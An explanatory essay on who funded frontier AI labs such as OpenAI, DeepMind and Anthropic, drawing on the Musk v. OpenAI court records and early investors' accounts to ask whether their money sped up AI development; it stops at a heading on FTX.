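# How wealthy individuals and corporate investors funded frontier AI labs, and whether their money sped up AI development

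## Who pays for frontier AI, and what a faster pace would mean

A frontier lab trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in Britain and the United States, and DeepSeek in China. These labs need large amounts of compute (the chips and processing time used to train, test and run a model), and someone has to pay for it before the model earns anything.

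Who pays for frontier AI has changed quickly. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure, according to *Leading AI companies*, a page where the research institute Epoch AI tracks the labs. Its revenue that year was $41 million, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, so customers covered less than a tenth of that spending and investors covered the rest. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, but its revenue had reached $16.96 billion, according to the company filing reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Other costs still left it with an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter.

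The main dates are these:

- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London; Google buys it in 2014.
- 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launch OpenAI as a non-profit that depends on donations; Microsoft first invests in 2019.
- 2021: Former OpenAI researchers, among them the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, start Anthropic.
- 2023: Musk starts xAI, and the hedge fund owner Liang Wenfeng starts DeepSeek in Hangzhou.
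- February 2026: SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, buys xAI.
- June 2026: SpaceX sells shares to the public and raises $75 billion, which later sales lift to $85.7 billion.
- November 2026: Anthropic sells shares to the public for $81.3 billion, and six chip and technology companies buy another $26 billion privately.

### Six sources of money

Donors receive no shares and are not owed repayment. They can attach conditions and usually expect the lab to pursue a stated purpose, but once the lab has spent the money, they can withhold little except future gifts.

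Individuals can also buy shares with their own fortunes. They stand to profit, but they may also care about the lab's purpose, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive matters. When DeepSeek first took outside money, in 2026, Liang himself put in about $3 billion, the largest contribution to a round of more than $7.4 billion, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. He told the other investors beforehand that he ranked research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human thinking in every area, above short-term profit, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

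Venture funds and asset managers invest mostly other people's money and must return it with a gain, so they eventually need a buyer for their shares or a stock market listing. The Japanese investment group SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, had been counting on a quick listing. SoftBank's shares fell 13% in a day in June 2026 on reports of a delay, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. Sovereign funds, which invest for states, have more to spend than most venture firms. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority both joined Anthropic's $13 billion round of September 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier voiced worries about money from authoritarian countries, but according to Euro2day's *Anthropic*, he accepted in a memo to staff that the company needed capital from the Middle East. States may also want a say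 in a company's decisions. China's state-backed AI fund was the only outside investor to keep voting rights in the DeepSeek round.

A corporate stake is a holding owned by a company that also sells to the lab, buys from it or competes with it. The return comes partly from the lab's spending, so a company that rents computers to the lab can gain from its stake even if the shares never rise, provided the lab keeps renting them. Amazon invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024 and became its "primary cloud and training partner", but got no board seat, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at $61.5 billion after latest round*. A year later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and the chip designer Nvidia up to $10 billion in a deal under which Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's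 *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

Lenders want repayment with interest and have no particular reason to care what the lab discovers, so long as it can pay. Some of the largest loans do not appear as the lab's own borrowing. In a deal known as Big Sky, a company set up solely to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic raised $35 billion, most of it backed by the chipmaker Broadcom, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. In supplier-backed debt like this, the supplier promises to cover part of the loan if the lab or the company it rents from stops paying, and it takes on that risk because the loan pays for its product.

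Revenue is the remaining source of funding. Customers expect a working product and get no claim on the company. But revenue also partly depends on the investors. Businesses can buy Claude through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and these cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. In its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic called the cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

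People who buy shares on the stock market are most like the venture funds, because they hope the share price will rise. At Anthropic, they cannot outvote the founders.

### Whose money counts as personal

Several of the most important payments do not fit neatly under any one of these headings. They are best classed as personal money if one person (or couple) both supplies and directs the funds, whatever legal structure is used.

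Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, passes this test fairly well. It awarded OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and most of its funds came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff investigated and recommended grants, so the couple had less direct control than donors who choose grants themselves, but no outside shareholder or taxpayer bore the cost.

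DeepSeek's funding is harder to classify. Liang made his fortune with the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose earnings paid for the lab at the start, and he held nearly 90% of DeepSeek before the 2026 funding round. Until then, the lab can reasonably be treated as one man's project. In the 2026 round, most outside backers, including the technology group Tencent and the battery maker CATL, had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. Liang therefore directs money that others supplied, and Tencent's share of it is a corporate stake in every respect except voting.

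Musk's companies show the same split on a larger scale. Days before SpaceX bought xAI, the carmaker Tesla committed $2 billion to the lab, according to BetaNews' *SpaceX Merges With xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Deal* (2026). Musk runs Tesla, but other people own most of its shares, so the $2 billion was mainly theirs. He had combined his ventures before. Tesla bought his solar company SolarCity with its own stock in 2016, and xAI absorbed the social network X in 2025, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX and xAI in $1tn mega deal*. The merger gave xAI a corporate parent, much as DeepMind has had since 2014, and that parent has had public shareholders since June 2026. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) offered 555,555,555 shares, which raised $75 billion at the eventual price of $135, and buyers who wanted to invest only in rockets also funded AI.

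### From money to capability

The argument that funding speeds up AI is that money buys compute and staff, which labs use to build more capable models. The staff use part of the compute for experiments, mostly small ones, to find out which designs, data and training methods work. The lab then uses a much larger block of compute to train a model with the methods that did best. If the lab chose well, the new model can do things the old one could not. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) makes the first half of this argument, that AI companies keep improving their technology by scaling up compute and labour.

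Some of what newspapers call funding never reaches the lab. In a secondary sale, employees or other holders sell their shares and the company receives nothing, as Epoch AI notes in the guide to its company data. A valuation is a price for the whole company, so it can be far larger than the amount raised. The round that valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 brought in $3.5 billion. SpaceX paid for xAI in stock, so the purchase put no new cash into the lab, although the lab could then draw on SpaceX's cash.

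A lab may not spend the money it receives right away. At the end of June 2026 Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents, equal to 80% of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. That cash includes customers' payments, so the figure doesn't show how much of the investors' money was unspent. Labs also use a good part of the compute they pay for to answer customers' requests rather than to train models. Anthropic expects some of the capacity it is now arranging to arrive only between 2028 and 2031, too late to have affected any model so far. When chips are scarce, a lab with more money may also outbid another lab, so that its gain is partly the other's loss.

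Strong models also help labs raise money, because they attract customers, and customers attract investors. In 2025, Anthropic first discussed raising $5 billion, then $10 billion, and finally raised $13 billion because investor demand was so strong. By then, its annualized revenue had grown from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in eight months. A chart in which rich labs have strong models therefore cannot show whether the money or the models came first.

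Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a lab doubles its training compute and its researchers find a method that needs only a third as much compute to reach the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold. Money can increase both factors, by buying compute and by funding the salaries and experiments that lead to better methods. Those methods can spread through publications or departing staff to labs that paid nothing for them, while rented chips serve only the lab that rents them.

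Capability itself is harder to measure, because any single test becomes useless once the best models score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model; Epoch AI links the tests through models that have taken several of them. The underlying method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the statistics behind school examinations that differ in difficulty from year to year. It places models and tests on the same scale and fits, for each test, an S-shaped curve:

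expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores about 73%, one 20 points above it 88%, and one 40 points above it 98%. A 20-point improvement therefore adds 38 percentage points to a score of 50% but only 10 to a score of 88%, which is why the index needs harder tests as models improve.

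Epoch AI cautions that an ECI score is an abstract number on its own. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and the step from 130 to 140 may matter more or less in practice than the step from 140 to 150. A single score also can't show that a model is strong in programming and weak elsewhere. The index is not wholly separate from the industry it measures. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind it, and some DeepMind safety researchers worked on that paper, though Epoch says the index is its own independent product. It is still more useful than any single benchmark for comparing models across dates and labs.

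### Three questions about a faster pace

People who say that a donor or investor "accelerated AI" may mean that the money helped one lab, advanced the frontier (the best model anywhere), or made a given capability arrive sooner. The same money could have done one of these without doing the others.

Suppose a gift raises a lab's best model from 120 to 126 on the ECI while a rival's model scores 130. The gift helps the lab but doesn't move the frontier. If the gift instead raises the model to 133, and the rival would have reached 133 four months later on its own, the frontier rises by three points and that level of capability arrives four months early. Later levels don't necessarily arrive four months early too. If the rival would soon have overtaken the lab anyway, a model scoring 150 comes out on the same day with or without the gift.

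A lab's own records are fairly good evidence of whether money helped it, because they show how much compute and how many researchers it paid for and what other money it had. Judging whether a gift or investment advanced the frontier or changed arrival dates also requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened, including what everyone else would have done, without that money. The rival's actual history can't simply be used for this, because the gift may have changed it. The rival may have reached 133 when it did only because the first lab's success alarmed its owners into spending more, or because it copied the first lab's method. Without the gift, the rival might have taken two years, in which case the four-month gap in the record would badly understate the gift's effect. Money for a lab that never leads can also have indirect effects, since it may alarm the leader into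 hurrying or slow the leader down by taking chips and researchers it wanted.

The most common reason to doubt that a funder made a difference is that another funder might have supplied the same money. China's state AI fund once planned to lead the DeepSeek round but ended up investing about $150 million. Whether the fund lost interest or Liang preferred other investors, the round still closed at more than $7.4 billion. Anthropic's 2025 round had more willing investors than first planned, which suggests that any one of them could have dropped out with little effect on the company.

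But other investors do not always replace a funder's money. In September 2026, OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Replacement money can also come a year later or in a smaller amount, and then the original funder's effect is the length of the delay.

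These funding rounds all involved famous companies with products to sell, so they are poor evidence about a non-profit lab in 2015. Such a lab had no customers and could offer its donors no shares or other return.

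## Court records: the donors who started OpenAI

Most of the evidence about OpenAI's first donors comes from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, which brought out emails, text messages and private notes going back to 2015. Each side has published the extracts that help it. Musk now owns a competing lab, and his case depended on his gifts having mattered, while OpenAI wanted to show that gifts could never have been enough. Messages and notes from the time therefore deserve more weight than statements made in court a decade later, and facts that both sides accept deserve the most.

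### A billion dollars pledged

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so he thought "someone other than Google" should get there first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In text messages that year he asked Musk to donate $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was critical, because he did not want to fund "something that goes in what turns out to be the wrong direction", according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Weeks later Altman told him he planned a pure non-profit, but in November Musk wrote that an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would probably be better, in an email that OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) reproduces.

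Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that figure would sound hopeless and told them to announce $1 billion. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide," he wrote, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024). OpenAI announced $1 billion in December 2015 and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

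The announcement was partly aimed at researchers. Higginbotham (2015), in *Here's Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI*, noted that Google, Facebook and Baidu were hiring most of the best people, and that OpenAI could offer them something different because it was a non-profit and promised openness. A large pledge may have helped recruitment even before anyone paid it, though no record shows how many researchers joined because of it.

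### What arrived

Musk conceded on the witness stand in 2026 that he had said he would commit up to a billion dollars and had contributed $38 million in money, according to *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). He gave $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020, according to the judge's summary of the undisputed facts in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Without the rent, the $38 million falls to about $25 million, or roughly five quarterly payments.

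For years, outsiders had no reliable figure for how much Musk had given OpenAI. The Tribune reported that in 2023 he first claimed to have donated $100 million, then "on the order of $50 million", while the news site TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million. How he gave the money probably explains much of the gap. He first gave through YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator, because OpenAI did not yet have its own tax-exempt status. Later he used donor-advised funds, charitable accounts in which the fund legally owns the money and the donor only recommends where it goes. Gifts made this way can appear in tax filings under the fund's name.

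OpenAI said in 2024 that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Adding the court's figure for Musk to that $90 million gives a total of at least $128 million, about an eighth of the sum announced.

The other donors' contributions are harder to establish. Gabe Newell, who runs the video game company Valve, gave more than $20 million, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk said Gabe Newell gets 'two thumbs up from me'*. *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at "something magical"* (Rivlin, 2025) reports that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman committed another $10 million after Musk left. The trial coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* describes an email in which Brockman asked Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, for money. He named Musk, Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel and Y Combinator co-founder Jessica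 Livingston as donors, and said he was giving $100,000 himself, though he never did.

| Donor | Amount the records support | What else they show |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | About $38 million | Last payment in September 2020 |
| Open Philanthropy | $30 million awarded | $10 million a year for three years from 2017 |
| Gabe Newell | More than $20 million | In early 2018, the only member of an informal advisory board |
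| Reid Hoffman | At least $10 million | Also covered salaries and operations when Musk withheld money in 2017 |
| Amazon Web Services, Alameda Research | No figure | On a list of major donors shown at the trial |
| Peter Thiel, Jessica Livingston | No figure | Brockman named both as donors |

The four donors whose amounts are known gave roughly three-quarters of the total. OpenAI could not always be selective about its donors, and it took money from Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted.

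### Open Philanthropy buys a seat

Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz and Tuna's grant-maker, gave OpenAI $30 million mainly to gain influence over it. It expected the main benefits of the grant to come from the partnership (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director oversaw safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and for analysis of future policy problems.

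Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, far more so than groups that worked only on reducing risk, and that a funder already involved with OpenAI would be better placed to react. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this much broader grant. The grant was general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art, so although it worried about AI risk, it was also paying for AI capabilities.

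The blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, its real gain was an endorsement. Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties that readers might question. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

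Open Philanthropy's money probably mattered more to OpenAI than Hoffman supposed. In November 2017 Musk complained that he had expected to be one of several donors but had supplied 70% of the cash, according to Brockman's notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). If that share was right and Musk's cash gifts by then came to about $25 million, all the other donors together had given about $11 million, only slightly more than one annual instalment from Open Philanthropy.

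### The 2017 fight over money and control

OpenAI's founders changed their minds about compute in little over a year. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the founder who led its research, told Musk that large computing clusters were useful but mattered less than top people with powerful ideas. By June 2017 he was writing that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Researchers had recently learned to use hundreds of processors in a single experiment, and he estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to be competitive had grown 10 to 100 times.

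In a July 2017 plan, among the emails OpenAI published, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models, and estimated that the research group Google Brain had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run for a year. He also wanted to grow the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. Donors could have paid for the GPUs, since $18 million was less than Musk gave in a year at his full rate. But Sutskever expected hardware spending to rise exponentially every year after that, and gave $10 billion as an upper limit for the hardware needed to build AGI.

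Musk did not dispute the need. Brockman wrote in a message that month that Musk had said the non-profit was definitely right early on but might not be right now. In August, OpenAI's program beat leading human players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

The founders then negotiated over a for-profit company, but the talks failed because they disagreed about who would control it. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, reported that he was close to immovable on owning 50–60% of it. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", although he expected this to change quickly, with his influence falling to about a quarter on a larger board. On September 15, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Five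 days later, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. Musk replied within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up.

The records are awkward for both sides. According to the judge's order on FindLaw, Musk insisted throughout on a philanthropic endeavour. But a few days after the hearing, OpenAI published fuller notes of the call described in the order. In them, Musk asks how to turn the non-profit into something "essentially philanthropic" that was also some kind of corporation, so he was not defending a pure non-profit. Brockman assured Musk that he wanted to continue with the non-profit structure, then wrote privately that if they switched to a for-profit three months after committing to the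 non-profit, "it was a lie". He also asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. OpenAI replies that he and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms for a commitment and so broke no promise.

Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, which by OpenAI's account would have immediately given it a billion-dollar budget. The team did not want to work at Tesla. For a few weeks, the founders considered selling a digital currency to raise $10 billion. Musk first backed the idea, then rejected it. He left the board on February 20, 2018, but continued to pay OpenAI's rent.

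Musk's reason for ending his donations is still disputed. He testified that he lost faith in the mission. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in the for-profit, told Fortune (2026) that Musk reneged on a billion-dollar commitment because he wanted to be in control. Khosla had a financial interest in OpenAI's version of events, but the 2017 emails show that the funding stopped during an argument about control.

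### From gifts to investments

Altman testified that the loss of Musk's quarterly gifts left OpenAI running "on a shoestring". It aimed to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Yet in December 2018 Altman told Musk by email that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. He may have been trying to sound confident to a former donor, or counting on money that investors had already promised. Either way, the email makes it hard to believe that OpenAI was close to running out of money by then.

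Musk's answer was that even several hundred million dollars would not do. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote.

In January 2018 Brockman reported that the wealthy people he and Sutskever were meeting had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's board. Investors' returns were capped, and the cap for the first round was 100 times their money. OpenAI's representative testified that investors' profits would have to pass $250 billion before the non-profit shared in the remainder. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company.

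OpenAI explained publicly that it would have to spend billions on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Rivlin reports that leading researchers already commanded $1 million a year or more, and that OpenAI had offered Sutskever $1.9 million to leave Google. Hoffman led the first investment round at Altman's request, although OpenAI had no business or product plan to show him. He called it a bet on "something magical". Four months after the announcement, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion.

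### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. A donor can create such a trust by giving money for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Musk said he had given to a non-profit that would openly develop AI for the public, and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a closed business and enriched themselves. He also alleged fraud and accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

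OpenAI (2025) asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to decide the case without a trial. It argued that Musk could not sue over cash he had given through intermediaries, that no trust existed, that nobody had made him an actionable false promise, and that he had sued too late. She refused in January 2026 and held that a donor may go to court to enforce the purpose of a gift. The ruling allowed Musk to try to prove that OpenAI had broken a promise, but did not decide whether it had.

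The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Musk told the court he had been "a fool" to fund OpenAI, according to Michigan Public (2026). He sought the removal of Altman and Brockman, the reversal of the for-profit structure, and $150 billion for charity. On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that he had filed both remaining claims, breach of trust and unjust enrichment, after the three-year deadline. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

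Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its donors. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. She had kept most argument about AI safety out of the trial. The case was not about whether the donors' money made AI advance faster, so the evidence on that point is incidental, which is perhaps a reason to trust it a little more.

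### What the gifts did for the pace

The gifts clearly built the lab, paying for its office, several dozen researchers and enough compute to win at Dota when OpenAI had nothing to sell. It is less clear whether the missing $870 million of the pledge held back its research. In 2016 OpenAI's research leader thought that people mattered more than computing clusters, and in November 2017 Brockman wrote that it needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". His statement is not decisive, because he was working out what to tell Musk, and five months earlier Sutskever had wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI was ready to "scale massively, given the resources", and that when it lost people it was almost always over pay. Lack of money probably began to limit the research some time between mid-2017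 and early 2018, well after the pledge.

Musk's contribution seems to have been replaceable by 2018. At his full rate he gave $20 million a year, and OpenAI raised more than twice that in 2018, even though it missed its target. Some of this money may still have been his, since he was paying the rent and Fidelity Charitable, which ran one of his donor-advised funds, appears among the major donors. But his money, name and promise to cover any shortfall may have been much harder to replace in 2015, when OpenAI was only a plan, than in 2018, when donors were supporting a lab with a staff and a famous result.

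While Musk was supporting OpenAI, he also drew on its staff to help Tesla. In early 2017 he asked OpenAI to help fix Tesla's self-driving software, according to OpenAI, and Sutskever, Brockman and two colleagues spent significant time on it. Tesla then hired one of the four, Andrej Karpathy.

The donations were not enough for OpenAI to compete with Google as its founders had intended. Musk and OpenAI agree on this, and Musk said so in writing years before he had any reason to sue. The most useful new idea of the period also came from Google, whose researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. One OpenAI scientist said he made more progress with it in two weeks than in the previous two years. The donors had paid for a team that could adopt the idea quickly, and in 2019 that team moved to a company that could raise the billions needed to compete.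 When Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, heard of Altman's commercial plans in March 2018, he wondered whether the big donors knew, because he could not imagine that they had gathered so much talent for others to build a "closed, for profit thing on its back".

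## Investors' own accounts: the first backers of DeepMind and Anthropic

The first investors in DeepMind and Anthropic have mostly given their own accounts in interviews years later, whereas OpenAI's early messages became public through Musk's lawsuit. Unlike OpenAI's donors, these investors bought shares, and some of them made a great deal of money. Two of the most prominent feared the technology they were funding. The fullest account comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build the internet phone service Skype and then backed both labs.

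### DeepMind's first money

Demis Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet the investor Peter Thiel, and got his chance in 2010 at a party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. Hassabis had once ranked second in the world among chess players under 14. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he planned to use the game to get Thiel's attention. Thiel and his venture firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) in DeepMind, according to Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023). *Ego, fear and money* describes Thiel as DeepMind's first major investor.

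Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who became known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, had introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Yudkowsky and Thiel were among the founders of the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the promise and dangers of AGI, where Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg both spoke in 2010. These details come from Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, a hostile history by the philosopher Émile Torres, who puts Thiel's investment at $1.85 million. Thiel was evidently interested in AGI before he met Hassabis, but neither account gives his own reason for investing.

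Tallinn also came to the subject through Yudkowsky. He read so many of Yudkowsky's essays that he wrote software to put them in order. In 2009 the two talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport, and Tallinn left convinced that AI was a threat to humanity. He invested in DeepMind in 2011, by Torres's account, and joined its board. According to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, he later told an Estonian newspaper that he invested in AI companies simply to be present and talk to people.

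Elon Musk invested for a similar reason. About two years after the party at Thiel's house, he gave Hassabis a tour of SpaceX and told him over lunch that he wanted to settle Mars in case of disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of that. He soon bought shares in DeepMind to be closer to the technology, despite his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run. Metz and colleagues do not say how much he paid.

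Thiel's money was probably hard to replace in 2010. Few investors were interested in AI, and a founder with several willing backers would be unlikely to spend a year preparing to meet Thiel. Sam Altman later wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find funding when AGI was "extremely outside the Overton window", the range of ideas that respectable people will discuss. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, but DeepMind's founders give a similar account.

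### The sale to Google

Private investors could not keep DeepMind competitive for long. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor, held an auction to decide which company would hire him and two of his students. His neural network had just recognised objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. The Chinese internet company Baidu had first offered $12 million. DeepMind joined the bidding but quickly dropped out, and Google won at $44 million, nearly twenty times what Thiel and his firm had invested in DeepMind.

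Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Once the largest companies began bidding for researchers, he decided he had to sell. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout than Google but refused their two conditions, a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Google accepted both and bought the lab for $650 million in 2014.

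By then DeepMind could have found money elsewhere, since Google and Facebook both wanted to buy it. Any effect the early investors had on its pace therefore came mostly between 2010 and 2012. Without them the founders might have started later or joined an existing laboratory. Google and Facebook might also have been slower to spend heavily on AGI if they had not seen DeepMind's program learn to play Atari games. Google's co-founder Larry Page wanted to buy the lab after he watched a demonstration.

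The sale gave Google full ownership of DeepMind and ended whatever influence the early shareholders had. Musk made a profit but was unhappy about the sale. DeepMind's new ethics board still held its first meeting, in August 2015, in a conference room beside his office. Metz and colleagues report that anger at losing DeepMind was one of his reasons for building a rival, OpenAI, later that year. If they are right, the investments of 2010 and 2011 also affected the pace of AI development through a competitor that none of the investors had planned.

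### Anthropic's first round

Fortune (2020) called Tallinn an early backer of OpenAI. However, Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, based on a 2023 interview with him, reports that he offered to pay for the lab's safety research and regularly met Dario Amodei and others there, but in the end gave it no money. Semafor's account is probably the correct one, because it is more specific and draws on Tallinn himself.

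When Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he contacted him at once. *Jaan Tallinn vedas 124 miljoni dollari suurust investeerimisringi* (Pokk, 2021) reported on June 1, 2021, that Anthropic had raised $124 million with Tallinn as lead investor. Dustin Moskovitz invested through Open Philanthropy, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also took part. Anthropic had no product yet but said it would build reliable, interpretable and steerable AI systems.

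Many of these people already knew each other. According to Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?*, Tallinn and Amodei had contacts in common through effective altruism, whose followers use evidence to work out how to do the most good. A lab with such contacts could raise money before it had a product, and if one sympathetic investor declined, it could ask another.

Sources disagree about Anthropic's value in its first funding round. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) puts it at $623 million, while the data firm PitchBook puts it at about $461 million. Torres writes that Tallinn "donated" $25 million of the round's $124 million, but he was buying shares. Forbes estimates that he paid about $60 million over the first two rounds. If the $25 million and $60 million figures are both right, he supplied a fifth of the first round and about 6% of the second.

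### "Displace money that doesn't care"

Tallinn told Semafor that he invested to "displace money that doesn't care". He later told the physicist Steve Hsu that he wanted to have a voice in the companies he backed and to take the place of investors who were not worried about AI. He said he was "always like a small investor" because his main constraint was to avoid accelerating those companies.

Tallinn apparently tried to invest in Anthropic without speeding up its research. According to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*, he asked Amodei to look for offers from venture funds before he invested, so that he could replace another investor without adding resources. If he supplied $25 million in place of a venture fund's $25 million, for example, the lab could buy the same chips and hire the same staff, but one of its shareholders would care about safety. Few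 funders have been so careful to replace other money before investing. But Ámbito published this in late 2026, after the shares had made Tallinn a fortune, and the request is evidence of what he intended, not of whether he did replace another investor.

Tallinn's plan works only if another investor would have offered Anthropic as much money as soon. If a fund would have invested only $15 million, the other $10 million from Tallinn is new money that the lab can spend on going faster. The displaced fund may also invest in another AI company, which would increase the industry's total funding even if Anthropic's budget stayed the same.

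People familiar with the investment told CNBC that Tallinn did not expect to make a profit, according to NDTV Profit. If he had good reason to be pessimistic, ordinary venture funds should also have been reluctant to invest, which would have made his money harder to replace than the plan required. Those funds may have been more hopeful than he was, however, and later events would have proved them right.

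Tallinn was a lead investor in Anthropic. The lead investor usually negotiates a funding round's price and terms, and others often wait for a lead before they commit. If Tallinn's decision brought in other people's money, he added more to Anthropic's budget than his own investment. When he called himself a small investor, he may have meant only that he never owned much of a company, which fits the estimates of his stake.

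Tallinn himself had doubts about Anthropic. He told Semafor it was "great to have this safety-focused thing" but that it was also "proliferation", because another strong lab would add to the competition and might speed up development. This worry is in tension with the displacement argument, because if venture funds would have paid for Anthropic anyway, the extra competition would have come without him. If they would not have, he helped cause it, as Torres and others charge. Tallinn is better placed than almost anyone to know what offers Amodei had in 2021, but he cannot know whether Anthropic's founders would have gone ahead on worse terms, or what they would have done otherwise.

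### FTX's $500 million

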